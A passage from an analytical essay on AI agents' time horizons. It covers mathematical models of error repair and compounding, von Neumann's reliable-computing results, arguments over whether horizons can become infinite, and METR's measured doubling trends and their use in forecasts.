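They conclude that long-run survival depends mainly on the repair rate r, but the fatality rate f has equal weight in the formula for H. Doubling r from 9 to 18 or halving f lengthens the horizon from 69 hours to 132. Holding emails for an hour before sending them may therefore lengthen an agent's horizon as much as finding mistakes twice as fast.

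*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a chain with more intermediate states to agents' runs, each of which ends in success or fatal failure. When failures are rare, the chain reduces to a process that engineers use to model fault discovery in ordinary software.

### When the agent can repair every error

Now suppose that no error is ever fatal and only the final state of the work counts. New errors arrive at rate a, and the agent repairs each outstanding error at rate m, so an error lasts 1/m hours on average. If it can work on all of them at once, the number outstanding settles into a Poisson distribution with mean a/m. Writing exp(x) for 2.718 to the power x, the long-run result is

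chance of no errors = exp(−a/m)

Task length doesn't appear in this formula. If an agent makes one error an hour and takes half an hour to repair each, a/m is 0.5, and the agent has a 61% chance of having no unrepaired errors when it stops, whether that is after ten hours or ten thousand. It makes far more errors in the longer task, but by the end it has almost certainly repaired all but the most recent ones.

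Miranda's recovery model, in which a text is either on course or off course, behaves the same way. If the text has a 1% chance of going off course at each step and a 9% chance of returning, it is on course 90% of the time in the long run.

The 50% horizon is infinite if a/m is below about 0.693, because exp(−0.693) is 50%. For an agent that starts with no errors, the chance of success after T hours is exp(−(a/m)(1 − exp(−mT))), which falls towards the long-run value as T grows. If repairs take an hour on average, the horizon is 4.6 hours when a/m is 0.70 and infinite when a/m is 0.69. This change in a/m raises the chance of success on very long tasks only from 49.7% to 50.2%. A tiny improvement can therefore make the horizon infinite, and someone using the agent might not notice any difference.

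An agent that repairs one error at a time does worse than one that repairs all errors in parallel, because the other errors have to wait in a queue. If errors arrive at rate a and the agent repairs them at rate m, the chance of finding no errors is 1 − a/m, provided that a is less than m. When a/m is 0.5, this chance is 50%, compared with 61% for parallel repair. If a is equal to or greater than m, the queue grows without limit and the chance of success falls towards zero.

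The original claim is therefore half right for this agent. The queue won't grow forever if the agent repairs errors faster than it makes them, but to finish very long tasks at least half the time, it must repair errors at least twice as fast as it makes them. For each success rate, the table gives the value of a/m below which an agent can maintain that rate on tasks of any length.

| Required success rate | Repairing all errors at once | Repairing one error at a time |
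|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Since only recent errors are likely to remain, a final review can remove most of them. Suppose an agent makes one error an hour, takes an hour on average to repair each, and works on all the repairs at once. Its chance of success on a long task is 37%. If it stops adding new work and spends three hours only on repairs, the chance rises to 95%, assuming the review introduces no new errors. The same three-hour review is enough for a task a hundred times as long.

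### When errors breed more errors

A wrong figure in a spreadsheet can cause an agent to write a wrong paragraph, which can then cause it to choose the wrong next step. To model this, suppose each unrepaired error produces new ones at rate b, in addition to those that arise by themselves at rate a. The agent still repairs each error at rate m.

Epidemiologists use the same model for infections. *Parameter estimation for a hidden linear birth and death process with immigration* (Bouzalmat, de Saporta and Manou-Abi, 2023) applies it to typhoid fever on the island of Mayotte. People there catch typhoid from contaminated food or water, pass it to one another, and stop spreading it once a hospital isolates them. These three processes correspond, in order, to a, b and m for an agent.

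An error lasts 1/m hours on average, so it directly causes b/m others before the agent repairs it. If b is less than m, each error causes fewer than one other on average and every outbreak eventually dies out. The long-run result is then

chance of no errors = (1 − b/m)^(a/b)

If b is greater than m, the number of errors grows exponentially. If the two are equal, the agent still returns to an error-free state from time to time, but the average wait is infinite. In the table, a/m is 0.5 in the second and third columns, and the last column gives the value of a/m below which the 50% horizon is infinite.

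| b/m | Long-run chance of no errors | Average number of errors outstanding | Limit on a/m for an infinite 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 28% | 5 | 0.27 |

When b/m is 0.9, the work has an average of five outstanding errors, yet it is error-free more than a quarter of the time because errors come in large bursts with quiet periods between them.

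Bouzalmat and colleagues also derive the probabilities for any length of time. The bursts build up slowly, so short tests can miss the danger. If repairs take half an hour on average, an agent with b/m at 0.9 has a 58% chance of having no errors after one hour, compared with 65% for an agent whose errors don't cause new ones. On very long tasks, the chances are 28% and 61%.

Software engineers used similar mathematics long before AI agents. In many early bug-counting models, the number of bugs could only fall. Kremer (1983), in *Birth-Death and Bug Counting*, let it rise as well, because debugging can fail or introduce new faults.

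Measurements of real agents give a rough idea of b/m. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), 40.4% of software engineering steps that came right after a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% of those after a correct step. For computer use, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%. If wrong steps caused the whole difference, each would add an average of 0.37 wrong steps immediately after it in software engineering and 0.53 in computer use. Both averages are below one, so a chain of wrong steps would usually end by itself. The true effect could be smaller, because hard tasks produce more wrong steps throughout, or larger, because a wrong step may cause other wrong steps much later.

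But an agent that returns to correct steps hasn't necessarily repaired anything. The same research found that agents rarely detected their first mistake and usually failed to recover from it. Some failed runs still ended on a step that looked correct.

### Errors that the agent never repairs

Suppose that the agent repairs most of its errors at rate m but never repairs a share u of them, because it can't undo them or never notices them. If the errors don't breed and the agent can work on several at once, its chance of success on a task of T hours is about

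exp(−a(1 − u)/m) × exp(−auT)

The first factor comes from repairable errors that are still outstanding at the end, and it doesn't depend on task length. The second is the chance that the agent has made no permanent errors, and it halves every 0.69/(au) hours. Unless u is exactly zero, the second factor falls towards zero as the task gets longer, so the horizon is finite.

The next table is for an agent that makes one error an hour. Its last column shows how far the horizon could extend with faster repair.

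| Share of errors never repaired | 50% horizon, half-hour repairs | 50% horizon, instant repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 hours | 6.9 hours |
| 1% | 20 hours | 69 hours |
| 0.1% | 194 hours | 693 hours |
| 0 | infinite | infinite |

If the agent never repairs 1% of its errors, making the other repairs instant lengthens the horizon from 20 hours to 69. Cutting the unrepaired share to 0.1% instead, with repair speed unchanged, lengthens it to 194 hours. The horizon therefore depends mainly on the share of errors that are fatal or never noticed.

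When today's agents recover from an error, they usually do so quickly. Duan and colleagues found a median recovery time of two steps, although the longest took 78. But the agents never recovered from nearly half of their errors. If each unrepaired error ruined its task, the agents' horizons would be only about twice as long as with no repair, and recovering faster from the other errors would add little.

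Success can also level off with a share above zero, if fatal errors become rare fast enough as the task goes on. For the 50% horizon to be infinite, the total hazard (the hazard rate added up over the whole task) must stay below 0.69. Suppose it grows by 0.3 in the first hour, 0.15 in the second, and half the previous hour's amount in each later hour. The total never exceeds 0.6, so the chance of success never drops below about 55%. A Weibull curve doesn't meet this condition for any positive k, because its total hazard grows without limit, only more slowly when k is small. The falling hazard rate that Hamilton found therefore wouldn't by itself make any horizon infinite.

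### Reducing the share

Many permanent errors might be repairable if agents used the information they already have. Wang and colleagues had Claude read the complete records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In 31% of the runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. These figures suggest that missing evidence wasn't the main obstacle, but they can't be used to estimate u because the sample excluded runs that repaired their mistakes and succeeded.

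Returning to an earlier point can make an otherwise fatal error repairable. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and working environment together, so that the agent can go back to before the mistake and still use what it learned from the failed attempt. This improved success rates with several models. It works only for an environment that the scaffold controls, and it doesn't fix a bad plan. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of their 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

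Another approach is to keep errors out of the places where they persist. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) points out that in a team of agents working for a lead agent, a helper's context disappears when the helper finishes, but an error in the lead agent's context stays for the whole task. A lead agent that reads 10,000 results itself has 10,000 chances to take in a wrong one. If 100 helpers each summarise 100 results, it reads only 100 summaries. This comparison assumes that a summary is no more likely to be wrong than a single result. However, the paper also estimates from records of real agents that each added layer keeps only about 54% of the useful findings.

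Checking each step before moving on reduces unnoticed errors, but a flawed checker lets some through. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* that if a share q of accepted steps is wrong, and q is the same at every step, a chain of n steps fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The probability of success, (1 − q)ⁿ, is the familiar pⁿ with the accuracy of accepted steps in place of the agent's own accuracy.

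For example, suppose an agent gets 5% of steps wrong and tries again whenever a checker rejects its answer. The checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones. About 0.55% of accepted steps are then wrong, and the 50% horizon rises from 14 steps to 125. A second, independent check with the same error rates raises the horizon to about 1,190 steps. Any fixed number of checks gives a finite horizon, but the number needed for a given success rate grows only with the logarithm of task length. An agent that knows roughly how long its task will be can therefore add enough checks to keep its chance of success constant.

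Zhao and colleagues also tested a checker that catches every error. GPT-6 Astra worked through chains of 16 calculations with very large numbers, making a mistake in about 4.9% of steps. Without checks, it completed 51 of 100 chains. On another 100 chains, a program checked the result after every four steps and, if the result was wrong, sent the model back to the last correct point. The model completed 99 of these chains, using the equivalent of about 25 model calls per chain instead of 16.

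The computation this method needs grows in proportion to the length of the chain, while the chance of success hardly changes. But here the program could compute the right answer itself, which is rarely possible in tasks people would give to an agent.

### Reliable computing from unreliable parts

In the 1950s, a computer might contain thousands of vacuum tubes, any of which could misfire, so designers had to deal with accumulating errors. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable machine from such parts in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), a set of lectures published in 1956. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), he had guessed that this must be possible because animal brains perform long chains of computation with noisy components.

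One of his examples is a memory cell that stores a yes or a no and has a small chance of flipping it by mistake on each cycle. If that chance is 1%, the cell has a 57% chance of holding the right answer after 100 cycles, and this falls toward 50% as the cycles continue.

His remedy was to run three copies of the machine and take the majority answer. Let η be the chance that each copy is wrong, and ε the chance that the part that counts the votes misfires. If the copies' errors are independent, the majority answer is wrong with probability

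ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

If ε is below one-sixth, the error rate settles at a stable level as the signal passes through one vote after another, however many stages follow. When ε is 8%, that level is about 10%. If ε is one-sixth or more, the error rate drifts to 50% and the output becomes worthless. A small difference in the quality of the parts therefore decides whether length matters. The limit of one-sixth applies to the most favourable arrangement, and von Neumann's proof for a general machine required parts that misfire less than 0.73% of the time.

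Copying the whole machine at every stage is impractical, since a calculation 160 stages deep would need more than 10⁷⁶ parts. Von Neumann's better design sends each signal along a bundle of wires and regularly brings the wires back towards agreement. It works if parts misfire less than about 1.07% of the time. With a misfire rate of 0.5%, a bundle of 1,000 wires gives the wrong signal in about 3% of operations, and a bundle of 20,000 does so less than once in 10¹⁸ operations. The bundle needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of operations, like the number of votes Meyerson and colleagues needed for the Towers of Hanoi.

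*Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) finds the exact noise threshold for formulas built from two-input gates, and proves that reliable computation is impossible at or above it, even with perfect input data. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) extends von Neumann's construction to signals with more than two values.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives a version for problem-solving that depends on the quality of the checker rather than the quality of the parts. It measures quality by how many times more likely the checker is to accept a right answer than a wrong one. In the earlier example, the checker accepted 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, a ratio of 9.5, so each independent check a step passed made the odds that it was right 9.5 times higher. If the ratio is 1, checking doesn't improve the odds. If the checks tend to make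 the same mistakes, adding more of them soon stops helping.

Von Neumann also needed errors to be independent. He assumed that every part misfires with the same probability whatever has happened before, and admitted that this was "unrealistic". His design shuffles the wires in each bundle to keep errors from lining up. Without the shuffling, he warned, a machine could store an error and keep reproducing it. Self-conditioning has a similar effect on language models, and starting each step with a fresh context helps prevent it.

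The copies in von Neumann's machine all do the same job, so they can correct one another. In a typical team of agents, each member works on a different subtask, so if one gets its part wrong, the others have no second version to compare it with. Dividing a job among a hundred agents therefore provides none of the protection that a hundred copies doing the same job would.

A single agent working in sequence also lacks protection for its memory. Gács (1986) notes that a computer made entirely of unreliable components must do much in parallel, because stored information decays unless the machine maintains it. *Self correcting two dimensional arrays* (Gács, 1989) adds that a serial computer can avoid this decay only if some part of it is safe from faults. An agent's files might serve as the safe part, since disks rarely corrupt data, but they also preserve any wrong values the agent saves.

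Von Neumann also started from a correct design for the machine and protected it only against parts that misfire. An agent often has to work out the design itself. If it misunderstands what the user wants and passes that misunderstanding to ten copies of itself, all ten may agree on a wrong answer.

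## Whether a time horizon can become infinite

An agent that repaired every mistake quickly enough could have an infinite time horizon, but even a small constant rate of fatal errors would make the horizon finite. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, expect infinite horizons for a reason that doesn't depend on how an agent repairs its mistakes. They assume that AI will eventually be better than people at everything people can do. This idea influenced AI 2027, the scenario their group published in April 2025, and their later forecasts.

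### The argument from human ability

The argument rests on the premise that people can complete tasks of any length, given enough time. An AI that is better than people at everything could do so too, so its time horizon would be infinite. But a horizon that doubles at regular intervals is finite on any given date. So if such an AI ever exists, time horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

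*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the project's December forecast, concludes that the time horizon trend "should eventually shoot to infinity". Supporters of this view find it hard to imagine an AI that can reliably do tasks that take a professional ten years but needs four more doublings before it can do tasks that take 160 years.

Kwa and colleagues made the same argument in the first version of METR's paper. If an artificial general intelligence (AGI) can complete every task that experts can, with a success rate of at least X%, its X% horizon is infinite. They added that such an AGI could complete tasks that take people arbitrarily long, but wouldn't be arbitrarily capable. The retitled version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, says only that an AGI "could technically have an infinite time horizon".

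Reaching an infinite horizon does require superexponential growth, but horizons could double at a steady pace until shortly before they became infinite. A measure based on human performance can also become infinite without any jump in AI ability. Suppose we rated chess programs by how long a grandmaster must think about each move to beat them. The rating would become infinite once no amount of thinking was enough, even if the programs had improved steadily.

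### Whether general skills make each doubling easier

The AI Futures Project also argues that growth may speed up earlier. Planning, keeping track of progress and noticing errors are useful on a project of any length, so an AI that has learned these skills may need few others to work on longer projects. The group expects an AI to need more new skills to get from one-second tasks to one-day tasks than from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks, although both are increases of roughly 100,000-fold.

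Current training gives models little practice at long tasks. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* guesses that about 90% of training is predicting the next token and another 9% is solving simple coding problems or writing short essays.

For example, suppose an AI needs 64 new skills to go from one-hour tasks to ten-hour tasks, 32 more to reach 100 hours, and half as many for each further tenfold increase as for the one before. Then 128 new skills are enough for tasks of any length. If the AI learns 32 a year, the first tenfold increase takes two years, the second takes one, and the horizon becomes infinite after four years in total.

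This argument treats a skill as something an AI either has or lacks, but an agent can be better or worse at noticing errors. If it repairs most errors quickly, halving the share it never notices roughly doubles its horizon. If each halving takes the same amount of time, the horizon grows exponentially but never becomes infinite. General skills would produce an infinite horizon only if the AI mastered them completely or improved at them faster and faster.

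In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform* (2025), Hilton doubted that any skill lets people do projects of arbitrary length. He thought a project of ten million person-years could be harder than ten projects of a million each, because someone would have to combine ten very intricate pieces of work. By the same reasoning, he said, if a chess player eventually mastered the game's general skills, rising from a rating of 3400 to 3500 should take fewer new skills than rising from 2400 to 2500. Hilton said this had not been true of chess.

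Lifland replied that a chess rating of 3400 is far above the best human players, who reach about 2800, whereas the argument about time horizons concerns AI reaching the level of a top human. He argued that an AI that can do million-year tasks is already essentially at that level, and that ten-million-year tasks would require only a tiny improvement, like going from a rating of 2799.99 to 2799.991. In his own programming, a ten-hour task often needs planning and consistent error correction that a one-hour task doesn't. He couldn't think of any such skill that a ten-million-year task would require but a one-million-year task wouldn't.

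Lifland acknowledged that the disagreement was mainly one of intuition and largely agreed with Hilton that existing measurements couldn't settle it. Their examples also leave out the task lengths that matter most for forecasts, from about a week to a few years. At those lengths, an agent may still need skills that shorter tasks don't teach, such as recognising that a design chosen months ago was a mistake.

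Hilton also gave a reason to expect the horizon to grow exponentially. An AI gets feedback half as often when its training tasks are twice as long, so doubling the horizon should take about twice as much computing power. If computing power grows exponentially, the horizon should too. The power law that Whitfill and colleagues measured also implies this, although in their data doubling the horizon took about 4.6 times as much computing power.

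In autumn 2026, Hilton wrote that progress in mathematics might count against his argument, which assumes that tasks requiring more output from an AI between one piece of feedback and the next also take people proportionally longer. He called this assumption speculative and quoted the AI researcher Noam Brown on how quickly mathematical ability had grown. The problems that models could solve had gone from taking a mathematician about five seconds to taking one minute, then ten minutes, then 100 minutes, with about a year between steps. The next step should have been about 15 hours, so Brown did not expect AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize, before perhaps 2028, but AI solved one in 2026.

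If such a problem counts as even 1,000 hours of work, the horizon grew 600-fold in about a year instead of tenfold. But a single solution doesn't establish a 50% success rate, and people announce AI's successes more often than its failures. One commenter put AI's success rate on Millennium problems at about 20%. Another suggested that these problems take people so long because nobody is competent to solve them routinely, which would inflate estimates of their length. Hilton asked for a study that corrects for such effects.

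### Whether people can complete tasks of any length

METR's data don't support the premise that people can complete tasks of any length. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an analysis from early 2026, uses the curve METR fitted to its human comparison group. On this curve, people succeed on half of tasks that take 98 minutes and 22% of tasks that take 16 hours. Extended beyond the measured tasks, the curve gives a success rate of about 3% for tasks that take a month. That figure seems to count every hour in the month, and counting only 167 working hours raises it to about 7%.

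The true success rates are probably higher. Kwa and colleagues encouraged participants to give up on tasks they might not finish in a reasonable time, and some gave up on tasks that seemed within their abilities. METR also says that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

Better incentives would raise the human curve, but the curve might still fall as tasks get longer, because METR measures a task's length only from successful attempts. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, so by this method it is a seven-year task. Many able mathematicians had tried and failed, and another seven years would not have been enough for most of them. An AI that couldn't prove a comparable theorem would not necessarily be worse than people at seven-year tasks.

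Other long tasks, such as building a large program from many simple parts that depend on one another, mostly need time and persistence. Skilled people might finish nearly all of these. So the mix of long tasks determines whether human success falls towards zero as tasks get longer, and METR has no tasks that take months or years.

METR's definition doesn't specify what very long tasks would involve. Most projects that take months require people to work together, but METR's tasks are self-contained. As METR points out, a three-year horizon could mean that an AI can do a three-year project with the feedback a manager would normally give, or entirely by itself. METR has no tasks with that kind of feedback, so its measurements don't support one meaning over the other.

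### How a superhuman AI could still have a finite horizon

METR's horizons measure how often an AI succeeds, not whether it succeeds more often than people. An AI could therefore beat people at every task length and still have a finite horizon. If its odds of success were always twice those of METR's human group, its 50% horizon would be 5.6 hours. If its odds were always ten times as high, the horizon would be about 100 hours.

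The original AI 2027 timelines forecast said it was unclear whether an AI would ever reach an infinite horizon under METR's definition, because its success rate might keep falling as tasks got longer. The forecast still held that horizons might become extremely long, which would lend some support to superexponential growth.

Faulty tasks also limit success. In his exchange with Hilton, Lifland guessed, without much confidence, that an AGI would have an infinite horizon on a version of METR's tasks with no bugs or ambiguities. He thought longer tasks were more likely to contain such faults. For example, if each hour of task length adds a 0.1% chance that a fault makes the task impossible, even a perfect agent has a 50% horizon of 693 hours. Someone at METR suggested in reply that if faults or inherently unreliable tasks limited success, METR could fit a different curve that allowed for them.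 That would remove an artificial limit on the horizon, but the agent's own errors could still limit it.

Another reply in the thread argued that almost any practical system has some small chance of error. If an AI completes million-year tasks 99% of the time, it should complete tasks ten times as long less often, even if each is just ten of the shorter tasks in a row. It would complete all ten about 90% of the time. If the risk is the same in every million years, the AI's 50% horizon would be about 69 million years.

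Lifland said this was his main reason for leaning away from an infinite horizon. But he also found it strange that an AI at the limits of intelligence would succeed only once in ten million attempts at tasks of some length, which is 1.6 billion years in this example. Such a horizon would be effectively infinite for any work that people might give an AI.

### The human-relative horizon

The human-relative horizon is the longest task length at which an AI is at least as reliable as the human comparison group, which is where their success curves cross. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* calculates it from METR's log-logistic curves, using the same human data that undermine the premise about tasks of any length.

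In the notation used earlier, the log-odds of success on a task of length t are β × (log H − log t), where H is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. Let Hₕ and βₕ be the human values. Setting the AI's log-odds equal to people's gives the crossing point X:

X = H × (H/Hₕ)^(βₕ/(β − βₕ))

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and a slope of about 0.81, compared with 98 minutes and 0.56 for METR's human participants. The exponent is therefore 0.56/(0.81 − 0.56), or 2.24, and X, the task length at which their success rates are equal, is about 4.8 hours. The analysis used unrounded figures and got about 4.5 hours. GPT-5 was more reliable than the participants on tasks shorter than X and less reliable on longer ones, where its success rate fell faster than theirs.

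As β approaches βₕ, the exponent grows without limit, and so does X if the AI has the longer 50% horizon. When the slopes are equal, the AI's odds of success are the same multiple of people's odds at every task length, so the curves never cross. The human-relative horizon is then infinite, even though the AI succeeds less often as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon under METR's curve would become infinite only if the slope fell to zero.

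The table keeps GPT-5's 50% horizon at 137 minutes and changes only its slope.

| AI's slope | 80% horizon | Human-relative horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 25 minutes | 4.8 hours |
| 0.70 | 19 minutes | 8.7 hours |
| 0.60 | 14 minutes | about 250 hours |
| 0.57 | 12 minutes | about 37,000 years |
| 0.56 | 12 minutes | infinite |

In the table, the human-relative horizon becomes infinite while the 80% horizon falls by half. An AI can therefore get a much longer human-relative horizon partly by becoming less reliable at easy work.

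### Evidence that the human-relative horizon grows hyperbolically

In the analysis, human-relative horizons doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizons doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. If both trends stayed exponential, the human-relative horizon would reach one month in December 2026 and the 50% horizon in November 2030.

It also compared an exponential curve with a hyperbola, which becomes infinite on a particular date. The comparison used the Akaike information criterion, which penalises the hyperbola for having three adjustable numbers instead of two. Each curve gets a weight, which is higher for the better-supported curve, and the two weights add up to 1. The hyperbola's weight was 0.99 for human-relative horizons. For METR's 50% horizons, it was 0.45, so neither curve had a clear advantage.

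The 0.99 depends on which models the comparison includes. The comparison left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which were far from the trend. Those two data points may be unreliable, because GPT-2 couldn't use the same scaffold as later models and METR had to substitute a similar model for GPT-3. But according to the analysis itself, the results are sensitive to such choices and need more data.

The slopes themselves give weaker support. They have tended to become shallower, but the trend explains only about 30% of the variation even among OpenAI's later models. Extending the trend suggests that AI would match the human slope around 2029, well after the hyperbola's date. The ratio of 50% to 80% horizons should also rise steadily as slopes become shallower, but in one commenter's list of OpenAI models it varied between about 3.5 and 6.8 with no consistent trend. The author replied that a regression on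 METR's own figures for OpenAI's models found a statistically significant trend, but that the trend across all companies became significant only with Claude Opus 4.5.

### Checking the projected crossing

The hyperbola implied that AI would match METR's human group at every task length on 2 September 2026. METR's results for Claude Opus 4.5 came out when the analysis was nearly finished, and an addendum puts the model's human-relative horizon at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. The previous figure, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, was 440 minutes.

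Most of this jump came from the slope, which converts to about 0.58 on the scale used here, close to people's 0.56. The curves put Opus 4.5 ahead of people at both ends of METR's range, with success rates of 96% against 93% on one-minute tasks and 33% against 22% on 16-hour tasks. So the crossing effectively came about nine months early when measured against METR's human group. But the comparison at 840,000 years means little, since both curves predict only a few successes in a million attempts at that length.

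When a commenter asked for evidence that Claude could already replace top programmers, the author replied that Claude had caught up with METR's existing participants, not with properly motivated engineers. The table compares METR's actual group with hypothetical stronger groups that would succeed on 50% or 80% of 16-hour tasks. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6, and the bottom figure for Opus 4.5, are rough calculations from METR's published horizons.

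| Human success at 16 hours | Projected date when AI matches people at every length | Opus 4.5's human-relative horizon | Opus 4.6's human-relative horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (METR's group) | 2 September 2026 | 840,000 years | effectively unlimited |
| 50% | 28 December 2026 | 36 minutes | 7 hours |
| 80% | 16 April 2027 | 6 minutes | 24 minutes |

Changing the human success rate at 16 hours from 22% to 50% cuts Opus 4.5's horizon from 840,000 years to 36 minutes. The dates move by only about four months because they come from a hyperbola that rises very steeply near its end, so they look more certain than the measurements behind them.

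Small changes in the AI's results matter just as much. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, as in METR's altered data, its human-relative horizon would drop from effectively unlimited to roughly 100 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also describes a fitting mistake that made slopes too shallow. This adds further doubt, because the gap between Opus 4.5's slope and people's was only about 0.02.

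METR has not published a human-relative horizon that could settle whether the later projections were right. By May 2026, it considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. Its November update reached about a work week, but relied mostly on estimated human times. Suppose a model with a 40-hour horizon has the same slope as Opus 4.6, 0.59. Compared with people who succeed on half of 16-hour tasks, it would have a human-relative horizon of about 190 hours. For that horizon to become infinite by 28 December, the model's slope would have to fall to 0.37. A 40-hour horizon alone is therefore not a sign that AI is about to overtake well-motivated people on tasks of every length.

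### How much the forecasts depend on it

The AI Futures Project's model has a setting, here called d, for how much progress each doubling of the time horizon takes relative to the one before. If d is 0.92, each doubling takes 8% less progress than the previous one. If d is 1, every doubling takes the same amount, and if d is above 1, each takes more than the last.

If progress is steady and the first doubling takes T months, the next takes dT, the one after that d²T, and so on. When d is below 1, the horizon doubles infinitely many times within T/(1 − d) months and so becomes infinite. The table shows this time, leaving out everything else in the model.

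| d | First doubling takes 3.6 months | First doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 years | 3.9 years |
| 0.92 | 3.8 years | 7.3 years |
| 0.99 | 30 years | 58 years |
| 1 | never | never |

The full model also allows for slower growth in computing power and for AI that speeds up AI research. It forecasts when superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at nearly all mental work, will arrive. With the default settings, changing d from 0.92 to 1 delays that date from July 2034 to after 2045. With assumptions designed to resemble the AI 2027 scenario, changing d from 0.85 to 1 delays it from December 2027 to November 2034.

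The model's date for an AI that can do all of an AI company's coding is similarly sensitive. METR calls the argument for an infinite horizon a good one, but notes that changing d alone can move this date between 2028 and 2050. With Kokotajlo's own settings, assuming exponential growth delays the date by five years, to 2034. But if horizons double every four months, as they had recently, the date is 2030 even with exponential growth. Kokotajlo also points out that changing d may require a different estimate of the horizon needed to fully automate coding, since it changes what a given horizon means.

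d can't yet be estimated precisely from measurements. If it is 0.92, the doubling time falls by only about a third over five doublings. METR's margins of error have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, so the estimate of a single model's horizon can be off by a whole doubling. Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* found that different growth curves fit the past about equally well but give very different forecasts.

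Forecasters don't need to know whether the horizon ever becomes infinite to predict its growth over the next few years. Going from a 40-hour work week to a 40-year career of 80,000 hours takes 11 doublings. If the first takes 3.6 months, all 11 take 3.3 years when each doubling takes as long as the last (d = 1), and 2.3 years when each takes 8% less time than the last (d = 0.92). The gap is much wider in the AI Futures model, probably in part because it projects slower growth in computing power, which would stretch out the remaining doublings.

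## Whether measured time horizons grow faster than exponentially

METR plots each model's 50% time horizon against its release date. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so going from one minute to two takes up as much of the chart as going from ten hours to twenty. METR then fits a straight line,

log₂ H = c + t/D

where H is the horizon, t is the release date, and c sets the height of the line. D is the doubling time, because moving D months to the right raises the line by exactly one doubling.

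Steady exponential growth is a straight line on this chart. Superexponential growth curves upwards, because each doubling takes less time than the one before. A piecewise trend has straight segments that meet at a kink, as might happen if a new training method permanently sped up growth.

These shapes are hard to tell apart until long after they diverge. In the table, all three trends start at one hour and reach 16 hours after 16 months. The first doubles every four months. The second takes about 4.7 months to double the first time, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The third takes seven months to double the first time and three months for each doubling after that.

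| Month | Exponential | Superexponential | Piecewise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 h | 1 h | 1 h |
| 8 | 4 h | 3.5 h | 2.5 h |
| 16 | 16 h | 16 h | 16 h |
| 28 | 128 h | 430 h | 256 h |
| 40 | 1,024 h | 410,000 h | 4,096 h |

At month 8, the highest and lowest horizons differ by a factor of 1.6, less than METR's usual margin of error for one model. By month 40, they differ by a factor of 400.

### From seven months to under four

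In March 2025, METR first estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months for models released since 2019. METR found that an exponential trend fitted the data much better than a hyperbolic trend or a linear one, which adds the same number of minutes each year. It also rejected an S-shaped curve, because growth had shown no sign of slowing and because the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny changes in the data would have greatly changed the predicted ceiling.

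That test ended just as the pace seemed to be changing. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, METR noted in its original report that horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but the evidence came from only six models.

In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and roughly doubled the number that take people at least eight hours. METR also re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The table compares the doubling times before and after the change, with 95% confidence intervals where METR gives them.

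| Models in the fit | Old tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figure for the whole period stayed the same partly because METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and kept their old estimates. But the straight line fitted slightly less well than before, as one would expect if the pace had changed.

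With the old tasks, the interval for models since 2023 included 196 days, so the apparent acceleration could have come from the choice of tasks. The interval from the new tasks excludes 196 days, which is reasonable evidence of a faster trend. However, an analyst who picks the starting year after seeing the chart will tend to find a break. The intervals also describe how results might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but the old and new sets overlap heavily.

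The November 2026 update put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, as Faisal reports, and the leading models' horizon at around a work week. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025, it would have reached only about eight hours by then. Growth has therefore been faster than the original seven-month trend for nearly two years.

These estimates don't show that doubling times are still getting shorter. The 3.6 months is longer than the 89 days, or 2.9 months, that METR had estimated in January for models since 2024. The two figures come from different tasks and models, so they don't show a slowdown either. A one-time increase in the growth rate around 2024, followed by steady exponential growth, would explain both figures at least as well as a growth rate that keeps rising.

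### Current horizons and their margins

The next table lists time horizons for some leading models. The first four are from Time Horizon 1.1, which gives GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 longer horizons than the old tasks did. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are from Cotra.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 0.5–1.8 h |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h | 1.2–3.4 h |
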